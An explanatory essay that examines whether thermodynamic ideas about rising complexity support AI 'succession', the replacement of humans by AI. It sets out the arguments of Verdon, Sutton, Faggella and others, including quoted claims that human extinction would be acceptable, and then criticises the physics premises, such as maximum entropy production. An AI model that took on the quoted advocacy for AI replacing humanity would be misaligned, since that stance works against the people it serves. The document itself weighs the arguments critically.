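# Do thermodynamic theories of rising complexity support the claim that AI succession is natural?

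## What is the argument from physics for AI succession, and who makes it?

In AI succession, AI systems replace humans as the beings that steer the future, or become the only such beings left. Successionists, who believe this would be good or that people should accept it, argue from several starting points, including physics. The best-known argument from physics comes from Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc). This movement, which began in 2022, advocates faster technological growth and justifies it partly by thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon writes that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe", which he explains as "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations".

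He still held this view in mid-2026, when he told the physicist Stephen Hsu, in an interview for a documentary film, that progress is rooted in the second law of thermodynamics and is therefore "inevitable". Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, makes a similar claim without the thermodynamics. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, Sutton called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe" and expected the outcome to be an "unalloyed good", according to the university's report, *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

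Advocates rarely set the argument out in steps. In its full form it needs four premises:

1. Energy flow makes matter grow more complex, or makes it dissipate more energy.
2. The same drive produces ever more intelligence.
3. The drive favours AI in place of humans.
4. What the drive favours is natural or inevitable, and so deserves acceptance.

Each premise can be false even if the ones before it are true. Energy flow might produce storms, chemical cycles and bacteria without any tendency to produce brains. If it did tend to produce brains, the winners might be humans who had better tools or had altered their own biology, not AI systems acting for themselves. Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims that observation and theory could in principle settle. Premise 4 contains a value claim, the bridge premise, which links "nature tends this way" to "people ought to go along with it". That claim needs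 its own defence even if the physics is correct.

### Entropy, free energy and open systems

Entropy is a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can tell about a system. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, makes the entropy S proportional to the logarithm of the number of arrangements, W. Air spread through a room has vastly more arrangements open to its molecules than the same air squeezed into one corner, so its entropy is higher. Air released from the corner spreads out, and nobody ever sees it gather there again. The second law of thermodynamics generalises this: entropy does not fall in an isolated system, meaning one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. (In a system of a few molecules it can dip for a moment. For anything of visible size the odds against a noticeable dip are so long that engineers can ignore them.)

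A refrigerator lowers the entropy of its contents without violating the second law of thermodynamics. Entropy falls as the contents cool because molecules with less energy have fewer ways of sharing it out. In the freezer, for example, water molecules that had been moving around lock into the lattice of an ice crystal. But a refrigerator is an open system, which in this debate means anything that exchanges energy, matter or both with its surroundings, and the second law applies to the refrigerator and the kitchen together.

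Suppose the inside of the refrigerator is at 275 kelvin (about 2 °C), the kitchen is at 295 kelvin (about 22 °C), and the machine takes 100 joules of heat out of the food. Heat carries entropy equal to the amount of heat divided by the temperature, so the food loses 100/275, or 0.364 joules per kelvin. If the motor uses 40 joules of electricity, the coils at the back release 140 joules into the kitchen, which gains 140/295, or 0.475 joules per kelvin. Entropy falls inside the refrigerator but rises by more outside it. The net gain of 0.111 joules per kelvin is the entropy production of the process, meaning the total entropy it adds to the system and its surroundings.

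Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. At a constant temperature, the usual formula is F = U − TS, where U is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. In the interview with Hsu, Verdon shortens this to "energy minus entropy". Electricity is almost all free energy, while lukewarm kitchen air holds plenty of energy but almost none of it can run a motor. An ideal refrigerator could have done the job above with 7.3 joules of electricity. The real one used 40, and the other 32.7 joules became heat without doing useful work. This loss of free energy as heat is called dissipation, and it equals the entropy production multiplied by the temperature of the kitchen (0.111 × 295 ≈ 32.7). If the inside of the refrigerator stays at the same temperature while electricity and heat keep flowing, the machine is in a steady state. An adult animal that keeps eating is also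 roughly in a steady state.

The same accounting covers life on Earth. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin, and the planet radiates nearly the same amount of energy back into space at about 255 kelvin. The outgoing radiation therefore carries away more than twenty times the entropy that came in, which is more than enough for forests, brains and cities to form without violating the second law. Physicists do not dispute this. But the second law only allows local order to grow, and premise 1 depends on something closer to a requirement that it grow.

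Premise 1 also refers to complexity, for which scientists have no single agreed measure. One could count the kinds of parts in a thing, or the levels at which small parts make up larger ones. One could also use the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a full description of the thing, but on that measure a random string of digits scores highest, and a disordered gas can score higher than a cat. Other proposals use the energy that flows through each gram of a system, or the rarity of the arrangements that perform some function. These measures rank things differently, so "the universe grows more complex" has no definite meaning until the speaker picks one. Premise 1 comes in two versions because dissipation, unlike complexity, has agreed units, and it matters which version an advocate is using.

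### Verdon's notes, step by step

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is the fullest written statement of the argument by one of the movement's founders, though Verdon describes it as a list of points put together quickly, and it would be unfair to read it as a physics paper. It starts with the origin of life, which Verdon attributes to "an out-of-equilibrium thermodynamic process known as dissipative adaptation". The term comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who hypothesizes that matter driven by an external energy source tends to reach states whose history involved reliably absorbing and dissipating work. Verdon makes the broader claim that matter rearranges itself to extract "energy and utility" from its environment, and uses them to preserve and copy itself.

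Verdon's central claim is that dissipative adaptation shows the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to "capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy". He bases this on what he calls the Jarzynski-Crooks theorem, after two established results about small systems driven by an outside force. In Gavin Crooks's result, the odds of a process against its exact reversal grow exponentially with the entropy the process produces, which is presumably where Verdon gets the word "exponentially". He doesn't show how to get from that ratio to a ranking of whole futures.

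Verdon infers from this thermodynamic principle that things that copy themselves do well, because a larger number of entities consuming free energy is "more optimal, thermodynamically speaking", and that evolution by natural selection is a special case of the principle. In a December 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he said more simply that a person produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass, and that life spreads because it seeks out pockets of free energy and burns them.

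Verdon describes intelligence as a "smaller timescale specialization of this adaptation principle". Natural selection adapts a lineage over many generations, whereas a brain can find a useful pattern in its surroundings within a lifetime, and so reach resources that slower adaptation would miss. This is premise 2, the most intuitive on the list. He adds that consciousness is a phase transition that intelligence undergoes once it passes some threshold of scale. He gives no argument for this, but later relies on it to assure worried readers that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage.

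The list then covers institutions, with companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs energy towards whatever helps civilisation to grow. Verdon cites a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which relates the rate at which natural selection raises average fitness to the variation in fitness within a population. From this he argues that a society should keep its variety high, let markets experiment, and avoid regulation that suppresses variation. This economic argument can be accepted or rejected without any view about entropy, but it matters in practice to e/acc because it supplies the case against slowing AI down.

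Verdon also states what people should do. He writes that one goal of e/acc is to help the adaptive principle accelerate. He later introduces the "will of the universe", which he puts in quotation marks and glosses as a bias. The fair reading is therefore statistical and requires no cosmic purpose: some futures are much more probable than others, and people who work with the odds will achieve more than people who work against them. The phrase still invites ridicule, as does his remark to Fridman that "the universe wants to produce more entropy".

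Even on the fair reading, Verdon changes what the bias is towards. Early in the list, he describes the universe as favouring matter that turns free energy into entropy. By the time he reaches the "will of the universe", the favoured civilisations are those that extract free energy and convert it "to utility at grander and grander scales". Entropy and utility are different, since a forest fire turns free energy into entropy very fast but few people would say that it produces utility. The thermodynamic theorems that Verdon cites do not include utility, and a bias towards entropy gives no obvious reason for hope.

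The last step extends the argument to AI. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Verdon counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists". He argues that most free energy lies beyond the solar system and that biological bodies are poorly suited to fetching it, so intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars. On this view, higher forms of intelligence will be better at finding resources and therefore "naturally statistically favored". He compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth was the centre of everything, and says humans would never have appeared if earlier species had feared every evolutionary fork.

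By 2026, in the conversation with Hsu, Verdon spoke less about producing entropy and more about persistence. He said that systems become more complex because each has to predict an increasingly complicated environment to survive in it. He also made explicit a value claim that the earlier list had mostly left for readers to infer. Suffering, he said, is not an objective quantity in physics, and the capture of free energy is "a much better metric for the progress of civilization". For a whole society, he measures this capture with the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. Verdon therefore does have a bridge premise, but he takes it to follow from the laws of physics, which is a much more ambitious claim than anything in Crooks's theorem.

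His view of what happens to humans is less settled than his critics tend to suggest. He told Hsu that he wants to "engineer a symbiotic outcome" between people and machines, and that he expects several paths at once, among them genetic change with AI's help, mergers with machines, and purely synthetic beings. He expects humans who stay as they are to lose fitness and die out, which he sums up as "accelerate or die". Others in the movement deny that they want humans to be replaced. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a Truthdig essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, quotes the investor Garry Tan, who said that e/acc does not mean replacing humans with robots. It also quotes an e/acc newsletter that lists human flourishing among the movement's core values. Torres suspects that such statements are marketing, and notes that Verdon confirmed in December 2022 that the consciousness e/acc hopes to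 preserve need not be human. The label "e/acc" alone is therefore not enough to identify someone as a successionist.

### Sutton's ages of the universe

Sutton draws a similar conclusion from history. His *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of undated lecture slides from about 2015, includes a timeline that begins with the big bang 14 billion years ago, the Earth 4.5 billion years ago and the first replicators 3.7 billion years ago. Next come sexual reproduction, nervous systems, humans (a million years ago), language, farming, writing, the industrial revolution and computers. Artificial intelligence and "super-intelligence" are last, with a question mark for a date. Labels down the side mark an Age of Replicators, in which the most prominent things are those that copy themselves, and an Age of Design, in which the most prominent things are designed.

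Sutton later used the second label in the title of a lecture, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (Sutton, 2025), and explained the distinction to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September of that year, in *Richard Sutton*. Sutton uses "replicate" to mean making copies of something without really understanding it. People can already produce new intelligent beings by having children, but they do not know how the intelligence works. A designer understands the product and can therefore change it in ways and at speeds that copying does not allow. Sutton expects AIs to design further AIs until construction replaces reproduction altogether.

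He places this among "the four great stages of the universe", in which dust collects into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed entities. He told Patel that humans should be proud of their part in the last transition, but also that it feels to him like a choice whether to see the AIs as offspring to celebrate or strangers to be horrified by.

Sutton's scheme does not draw on thermodynamics. He offers no quantity that rises from stage to stage and no mechanism that pushes one stage into the next, so the scheme supports premises 1 and 2 only in the way that a striking sequence of past events can suggest a direction. The sequence is also short, and Sutton chose its stages by looking back from the latest one, which leaves out planets where the later stages never occurred. The earlier stages also persist. Stars still burn, planets still circle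 them, and bacteria have outlasted nearly everything that evolved since. If designed minds followed the earlier pattern, one would expect them to exist alongside living things, perhaps at the expense of some, so the list gives no particular reason to expect that they will replace humans.

His other grounds for expecting succession are social and economic. In the slides from about 2015, he put the chance of human-level AI at "say 90%", assuming that humanity does not destroy itself first. He attributed this to economic incentives and to the number of independent actors who would have to hold back to prevent it. In recent talks he has preferred the word "inevitable", supporting it with a four-part argument about the lack of global agreement and the flow of power to the most intelligent agents.

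### Older versions and present spread

The idea that machines are the next stage of evolution is decades old. According to Truthdig, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in a 1989 article that humanity had no more than a century left, said he was cheerful about it, and suggested ways to speed up the change. He called the coming machines the children of our minds. He gave a biological explanation, in which a four-billion-year arms race among genes had finally produced a successor that did not need them.

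Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, divided the history of the universe into six epochs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), beginning with physics and chemistry and ending with intelligence that spreads through the cosmos. He expected humans to merge with their machines, so he is more a forerunner of the argument than a strict successionist. James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, predicted in *Novacene* (2019) that electronic beings far quicker than humans would take over as the leading form of life. He thought they would have a reason to preserve organic life, since they too would need a cool planet.

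Among AI researchers, Jürgen Schmidhuber comes closest to the complexity version of premise 1. A Truthdig essay quotes him as accepting that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and finding grandeur in a scheme that is "leading the universe from lower complexity towards higher complexity". The same essay attributes to Google co-founder Larry Page the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. That wording is physicist Max Tegmark's summary of what Page argued in conversation, so it is more reliable evidence of Page's general position than of his reasons.

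It is hard to say how widely people in the AI industry hold such views today. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described an invitation-only symposium that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its subject was the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that work on US policy. Vox concluded that this is "not a fringe view". Attendance is weak evidence of that, because people go to events out of curiosity and one keynote speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Participants' opinions also varied. Some wanted to enhance humans or merge them with AI, while a researcher from a major AI company said that human extinction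 would be acceptable "on the cosmic level", since the human spirit would survive in the text that had trained the machines.

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk gave the idea its largest audience so far when he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Émile Torres, 2026) reproduces the post, which had more than five million views, and responses from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who both took it as an endorsement of a successor species. The metaphor does suggest that, but Musk did not say in the post whether he thinks the bootloader should disappear once it has done its job, and he gave no argument, from physics or anything else. According to Vox,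 Larry Page had accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for opposing a takeover by digital minds.

The word "successionist" fits only some of the people who imagine a future without present-day humans. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who would let independent AIs displace humanity from people who want to become digital beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres objects to both, and thinks the newer term "successionist" hides how much they share. The difference matters to the argument from physics because a general drive towards intelligence could just as well favour enhanced humans, which would make premise 3 false. Sutton allows for this possibility, since he told Patel that he considers succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable.

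### Three conclusions that advocates run together

A successionist may mean that AI succession will happen, that people should accept it, or that people should hasten it. The first claim is a forecast, and the second is about how people should view succession and whether they should resist it. Someone could believe the second without doing anything to hasten succession. The third claim recommends action and needs more support than the others, because even someone who was sure succession would happen and content with it might prefer that it happen in a thousand years rather than ten.

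In his talks, Sutton moves easily from forecasting AI succession to recommending it. In the abstract of his February 2026 lecture, *The future of AI*, he writes that one can regard AI as an inevitable stage in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced", bravely and proudly. The words "in which case" express premise 4. He had made the same appeal in Shanghai the previous September, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The acceptance he asks for is sometimes quite mild, and one could agree to most of it and still refuse to be replaced. In the closing slides of *Creating Human-level AI*, for example, he recommends sharing power with AIs and setting up legal and political institutions so that this works out well, and he tells people to "lose your sense of entitlement". He also predicts that conventional humans will be less important.

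Verdon goes furthest, moving from predicting AI succession to urging that it be hastened, and he also relies most on thermodynamics. The table sorts the main figures by the reasons they give in the statements described above or, for Derek Shiller, below.

| Advocate | Main ground | Appeals to thermodynamics? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon | Bias of matter towards energy capture and intelligence | Yes | It will happen and people should hasten it |
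| Schmidhuber | Rise from lower to higher complexity | No | It will happen and is acceptable |
| Sutton | Stages of the universe; incentives and power | No | It will happen and people should embrace it |
| Moravec | Machines as humanity's descendants | No | It will happen and people should help it along |
| Page | Next step in cosmic evolution | No | It is desirable and people should not stop it |
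| Faggella | Greater value of AI minds | No | People should allow a worthy successor |
| Shiller | Better lives for artificial creatures | No | People should bring it about |

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who opposes successionism, collected arguments for it in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Physics makes up a small part of the collection, and more of it concerns the moral status of AIs, their resemblance to children, the faults of humanity, and the futility of resistance. Some of the inevitability arguments are purely economic. For example, Kulveit quotes an essay in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten a technological revolution or wait for others to start it. They base this on how technology develops and how competition works, without referring to entropy.

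The arguments based on value have even less to do with physics. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame that humanity currently carries, and asks why a better carrier should not take it over. Shiller, a philosopher quoted by Truthdig, reasons that people will probably be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, that these beings could have better lives than humans do, and that humans should therefore "engineer our extinction" and leave the planet's resources to them. His argument is about welfare and what people owe to beings who do not exist yet, and it does not depend on whether complexity tends to rise.

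## Does the second law require complexity to rise?

The second law of thermodynamics allows a seedling to grow but does not require it, because total entropy also rises when sunlight only warms bare soil. The Moon has received about as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth for more than four billion years, yet nothing has ever grown on its surface. Its dark rock turns most of that light into heat, which is fully consistent with the second law.

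In some cases the second law requires order. A gram of water that freezes at −10 °C loses about 1.14 joules per kelvin of entropy, but the heat it gives off adds about 1.19 to the cold air around it. Total entropy is higher with ice than with liquid, so the water ends up as ice. Rupe and Crutchfield (2023), in *On Principles of Emergent Organization*, stress that such order exists because of the second law, not in spite of it. This kind of order occurs at equilibrium, when nothing flows or changes any more. Entropy has then reached the highest value the circumstances permit, and physicists can predict the state from that fact alone.

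Equilibrium produces crystals and uniform gases. Organisms, storms and data centres depend on a continuing flow of energy, so they cannot persist at equilibrium. Verdon's claim that the second law makes progress inevitable therefore needs a further rule for predicting which states such driven systems will reach, as the maximum-entropy rule does for systems at equilibrium, such as ice.

### Cream in coffee

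Cream poured gently onto black coffee briefly forms a flat layer on top. A few minutes later the whole cup is light brown. Entropy rises the whole time, but the cup's appearance is easy to describe at the start and end and hard to describe in between, when tendrils of cream curl through the coffee. The universe seems to have a similar history, from a smooth, hot plasma at the start, to stars and planets now, to a thin, even spread of particles in roughly 10<sup>100</sup> years.

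The physicist Sean Carroll wanted a quantity that would rise and fall in this way while entropy only rose. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the problem in a blog post, *The First Law of Complexodynamics*. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) then tried to measure such a quantity in a simulated cup, the "coffee automaton". The cup is a square grid that starts with cream particles filling the top half and coffee filling the bottom half. In the interacting version, each step swaps one pair of neighbouring particles of different kinds. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves at random, and any number can share a cell.

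The researchers measured complexity by compressing a blurred picture of the cup. Their program replaced each cell with the average of the square around it and sorted the averages into three shades: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. It then compressed the result with gzip, a common file-compression program. The researchers used the compressed file's size as the measure of complexity because a picture with a short description compresses well. Blurring removes random speckle, which would otherwise give the fully mixed cup the highest score. To measure entropy, they used the compressed size of the unblurred picture.

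At first both versions behaved as hoped, with entropy rising and levelling off while complexity rose and then fell. But where the cup is almost exactly on the boundary between two shades, tiny fluctuations cause neighbouring cells to be sorted into different shades, which adds a ragged line to the picture that corresponds to nothing in the cup. The researchers therefore repeated the test with seven shades and evened out cells that were one shade away from most of their row. The complexity peak flattened in the non-interacting version but survived in the interacting one.

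They also proved that the non-interacting version never becomes complex. Its particles start evenly spread along each row and move independently, so the number in any sufficiently large block stays close to an average that depends only on the block's height in the cup and the time elapsed. A short program can therefore calculate the blurred picture from the size of the grid and the number of steps.

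A few days after the paper appeared, Brent Werness, a probability theorist at the University of Washington, found that a 2009 theorem ruled out the remaining peak too. In a blog post also titled *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson reported that the interacting version never becomes complex, and that the peak had probably come from ragged borders that the second test had not fully removed. He stood by the measure and by the general idea that complexity rises and falls, but concluded that particles which wander at random and bump into each other are not enough to produce it. He suggested a better candidate, a tendril of cream whose tip wanders through the coffee and leaves a trail.

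The corrected automaton result is better evidence about premise 1 than the original would have been. Entropy in the simulated cup rises from near its minimum to its maximum, and no complex structure forms on the way. Rising entropy is therefore not sufficient for even temporary complexity. Tendrils form in a real cup because the moving liquid drags and folds the cream. That behaviour comes from fluid mechanics, and a different substance with the same rise in entropy can lack it.

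The eventual fall in complexity is less of a problem for successionists, who can accept that all structure will disappear in the very distant future and still hold that the universe is becoming more complex today. A sealed cup is also a poor model of a planet that keeps receiving energy from sunlight.

### A forecast that complexity has peaked

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argues that complexity is about to start declining. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) defines complexity as the rate at which entropy changes, C = dS/dt. If entropy follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, complexity follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks where entropy grows fastest.

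To find out where the world is on this curve, Modis lists 28 milestones from the big bang to the internet and assumes that all are equally important. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so the complexity it adds is inversely proportional to that time. The milestones get closer together towards the present, so the complexity each one adds rises steeply, and a bell curve fitted to these values peaks at about the 28th milestone, in the 1990s. An exponential curve, which would keep rising, fits about as well except at the last point. But it implied five more milestones between 2009 and 2021, and Modis saw none of comparable importance. His bell curve put the next two at about 2033 and 2078.

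Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the exercise with 14 milestones of human history, from the domestication of fire to the emergence of AI in 2023. The peak again falls at about the present, and Modis expects the next comparable milestone around 2050. On this account, AI arrives at the peak, and less and less complexity follows.

Modis concedes in the later paper that the definition fails for systems in equilibrium, where entropy has stopped changing and the formula wrongly gives zero complexity. He keeps it as a qualitative guide, arguing that complexity in equilibrium is at least very small. But the problem is wider than he allows, because an adult animal in a steady state also has roughly constant entropy. The definition would give the animal almost no complexity, and it would make a bomb extremely complex as it exploded.

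The list of milestones is no more reliable. Modis himself raises the objection that recent events may look more crowded because people remember them better, and replies that the most important events survive in memory. Still, the data depend on which events a handful of people, and in the later paper ChatGPT, happened to select as important. Both papers also cite the coffee automaton as quantitative support, without the correction. Opponents of AI succession would do well not to rely on this forecast, since it is no better as evidence than Sutton's list of stages, which points to the opposite conclusion.

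### Minimum entropy production

A liquid heated gently from below stays still and conducts the heat upward. At a critical temperature difference, it suddenly starts to circulate in a lattice of cells, often hexagonal. Henri Bénard first studied this in 1900, and it is still the standard example of an energy flow creating order. A selection principle, meaning a rule for which state a system settles into, might explain the cells the way maximum entropy explains ice. Driven systems produce entropy all the time, so physicists looked for a rule about the rate. Perhaps a system settles into the state that produces entropy most slowly, or the one that produces it fastest.

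The first candidate was minimum entropy production. In 1848 Gustav Kirchhoff found that currents in an electrical network distribute themselves so as to produce as little heat as possible. For example, if 3 amperes reach a fork with 1 ohm of resistance on one branch and 2 ohms on the other, 2 amperes take the 1-ohm branch and 1 ampere takes the 2-ohm branch. The heat is then 2² × 1 + 1² × 2 = 6 watts, whereas an even split would produce 6.75. Ilya Prigogine, a chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1977, proposed a general version, in which a system close to equilibrium settles into the steady state with the lowest entropy production that its circumstances allow.

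This is the opposite of what Verdon's argument requires. *About the maximum entropy principle in non equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2015) even infers that evolution should promote organisms that minimise their entropy production. The paper then warns that the principle of minimum entropy production isn't general, and a metal rod is a simple counterexample.

Rupe and Crutchfield use the rod as a counterexample, and it is easy to put numbers to it. Let the rod have length L, with one end at 600 kelvin and the other at 300, and let its conductivity κ be the same at every temperature. The entropy production of the whole rod is then

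∫ κ (dT/dx)² / T² dx,

taken from one end to the other. In the real steady state the temperature falls in a straight line, so the middle is at 450 kelvin. The heat flow is 300κ/L, and the entropy production is that flow times (1/300 − 1/600), or 0.500 in units of κ/L.

A different profile minimises the integral: T = 600e<sup>−x ln 2/L</sup>, in which temperature falls by equal ratios over equal distances. The middle of the rod is then at 600/√2, or about 424 kelvin, and the entropy production is (ln 2)², or 0.480. There is no maximum, because squeezing the whole temperature drop into an ever shorter piece of the rod raises the entropy production without limit.

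| Temperature profile | Middle of the rod | Entropy production (κ/L) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (the minimum) | 424 K | 0.480 |
| Straight line (the real steady state) | 450 K | 0.500 |
| 600 K for nine-tenths of the rod, then an exponential fall | 600 K | 4.80 |
| 600 K for 99 hundredths, then an exponential fall | 600 K | 48.0 |

If a rod started with the exponential profile, twice as much heat would enter as left, because the slope is twice as steep at the hot end as at the cold end. The rod would warm up until the profile was straight, and its entropy production would rise from 0.480 to 0.500. If the rod started with the whole temperature drop in its last tenth, its entropy production would fall from 4.80 to 0.500. In both cases the rod settles where the heat flow is even, whether that raises or lowers entropy production.

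Prigogine's rule works as an approximation when the end temperatures are close. With ends at 303 and 300 kelvin, the straight and exponential profiles differ in entropy production by less than one part in 100,000. Rupe and Crutchfield point out that even then the rule adds nothing, because the ordinary law of heat conduction already gives the answer. That law also gives the right answer for 600 and 300 kelvin.

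### Dissipative structures

Prigogine and his colleagues proposed a second test for systems far from equilibrium. They took a small disturbance of a steady state, multiplied the change in each flow by the change in the force that drives it, and called the sum of these products the excess entropy production. A positive sum was supposed to mean that the state was stable, and a negative one that it would give way to another, such as a pattern of convection cells. Prigogine called the resulting patterns dissipative structures because they last only as long as energy flows through them and dissipates.

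The patterns are real, but the test fails. In a series of letters to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Joel Keizer and Ronald Fox presented cases where the test gave the wrong answer about stability. According to Rupe and Crutchfield, nobody has rebutted Fox's last counterexample. They also cite the physicists Philip Anderson and Daniel Stein, who judged the idea "simply incorrect" in the few cases where it had a definite meaning. The latest edition of Prigogine's textbook with Dilip Kondepudi states that, far from equilibrium, "there is no such general principle for determining the state of the system". Rupe and Crutchfield class dissipative structures as a failed theory of self-organisation and complain that many writers still cite it, unaware of the refutation.

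Physicists predict convection without using entropy. They write down the equations for the flow of heat and liquid, add a small ripple to the motionless state, and calculate whether the ripple dies away or grows. Every ripple dies away below a critical temperature difference, but just above it, ripples of one particular width grow and set the size of the convection cells.

Bénard's convection cells need a flow of energy, but whether they form at a given temperature difference depends on the properties of the liquid and the shape of its container, details that no general rule about dissipation would supply. Lord Rayleigh first tried to calculate when the cells would form, assuming that the liquid moves because warm liquid is lighter. His prediction disagreed with Bénard's measurements, and for decades nobody knew why. Bénard had left the surface of the liquid open to the air, where differences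 in surface tension matter more than differences in density. J. R. A. Pearson later based a calculation on surface tension, and it matched the experiments.

### Maximum entropy production

The opposite rule, that driven systems settle into the state of greatest entropy production, would help successionists most. *Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* (2009) traces this rule to Garth Paltridge, an atmospheric physicist who applied it to the Earth's climate in the 1970s. The paper restricts the rule to systems with many degrees of freedom, meaning many independent ways to move or change.

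Bruers (2007), in *Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states*, explains the basic idea with two boxes, one for the equator and one for the poles. The equator receives more sunlight, and air and water carry part of the heat towards the poles, where it escapes into space. The entropy production of this transport depends on how much heat flows and on the temperature difference it flows across. Production is zero when no heat flows, and also when so much flows that the temperatures become equal, so it reaches a maximum somewhere in between. If the equator would be 40 degrees warmer than the poles without any transport, and the difference shrinks in proportion to the flow, production is greatest at a difference of about 20 degrees.

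Paltridge assumed that the real climate sits at this maximum, and the heat flow he obtained was close to the observed one, although his model contained no winds or ocean currents. Other researchers have used the method for the atmospheres of other planets, for electric arcs, and for enzymes that make the cell's fuel. This work is the best evidence for any rule of this kind. But Paltridge maximised only the entropy produced by heat transport. He left out the entropy produced when sunlight at nearly 6,000 kelvin turns into warmth at the surface, which accounts for most of the planet's total. His success therefore offers little support for the idea that whatever dissipates most overall tends to prevail.

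Bruers tested the rule on a set of chemical reactions modelled on a food web, with a resource, a consumer and a predator that eats both. The concentrations settle at values that do not maximise entropy production. At some levels of resource supply, the system has two stable states, and the one that produces more entropy can be the less stable. Bruers knew of no real reactions with exactly these dynamics, but the model breaks no known law of physics. He observes that if no such case could occur in nature, that would itself be a new physical law.

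Evidence from convection is mixed. When a liquid first changes from conduction to a pattern of convection cells, it carries more heat and produces more entropy, as the rule predicts. But in some computer simulations of a second change, from one pattern of cells to another, the new stable pattern carried less heat than the unstable one it replaced. Defenders of the rule question how the simulations measured stability and averaged the results.

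### Dewar's derivation and its critics

The maximum entropy production rule works in some cases and fails in others, so it needs a derivation that explains when to trust it. Roderick Dewar offered one in two papers, published in 2003 and 2005. He started from MaxEnt, a method of inference that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed. Under this method, someone who knows only a few facts about a system should choose the probabilities with the highest information entropy that fit those facts, because this avoids assuming anything else. For a die known only to have six faces, each face gets a probability of one-sixth. Dewar applied MaxEnt to whole histories of a driven system and concluded that we should expect a state of maximum entropy production.

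Critics attacked the derivation on several grounds. In *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (2007), Bruers showed that close to equilibrium the first paper's argument leads to minimum entropy production, the opposite of what Dewar wanted. Paquette (2017), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach*, reports that Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker found that the derivation uses approximations outside the range where they hold. Paquette's own, more basic objection is that Dewar fixed only the starting conditions and the average flows across the system's boundary, so any two histories that agree on those must have the same probability.

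Paquette's counterexample is a speck of dust jostled by the molecules of a liquid. It compares two possible histories in which the speck starts and ends at rest. In the first, the speck drifts slowly. In the second, a run of unlikely collisions accelerates it to high speed and then stops it. Both histories have the same starting energy and average energy flow, so Dewar's method makes them equally likely. The standard theory of such motion makes the second far less likely, because a history's probability falls exponentially with the square of the speed reached. If the slow history has a relative weight of e<sup>−1</sup>, one with twice the peak speed has a weight of e<sup>−4</sup>, about a twentieth as much.

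Two leading defenders of the principle, Leonid Martyushev and Vladimir Seleznev, also called the attempts to derive it "so far unconvincing" in a 2006 review, which Di Vita (2014) quotes in *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions*. Di Vita describes a class of systems, including certain waves and electrically conducting fluids, in which a steady state can be stable only if its entropy production is at a minimum.

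### What the defenders are defending

Martyushev and Seleznev (2013), in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, answer that most counterexamples target a mistaken version of the principle. The classical form, which the engineer Hans Ziegler formulated, applies at each point of a material and relates the flows there to the forces that drive them. It can be used to derive the law of heat conduction, for example, but it is misused when someone adds up entropy production over a whole rod and looks for an extreme value. They suspect that Paltridge's sum over the whole planet worked because his problem happened to be nearly linear, with flows roughly proportional to forces, but they admit that they have no final answer.

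This defence greatly weakens the successionist's argument. Martyushev and Seleznev write that once the principle has helped to supply the equations, it implies nothing about their solutions, and entropy production "can demonstrate here any behavior". These solutions include storms, convection cells and living things. Polettini (2013), in *Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime*, finds that even the classical principle fails once flows stop being proportional to forces, and gives a simple three-state system as an example. He argues that close to equilibrium, the steady state follows from minimum entropy production, while the maximum principle only constrains how strongly flows respond to forces.

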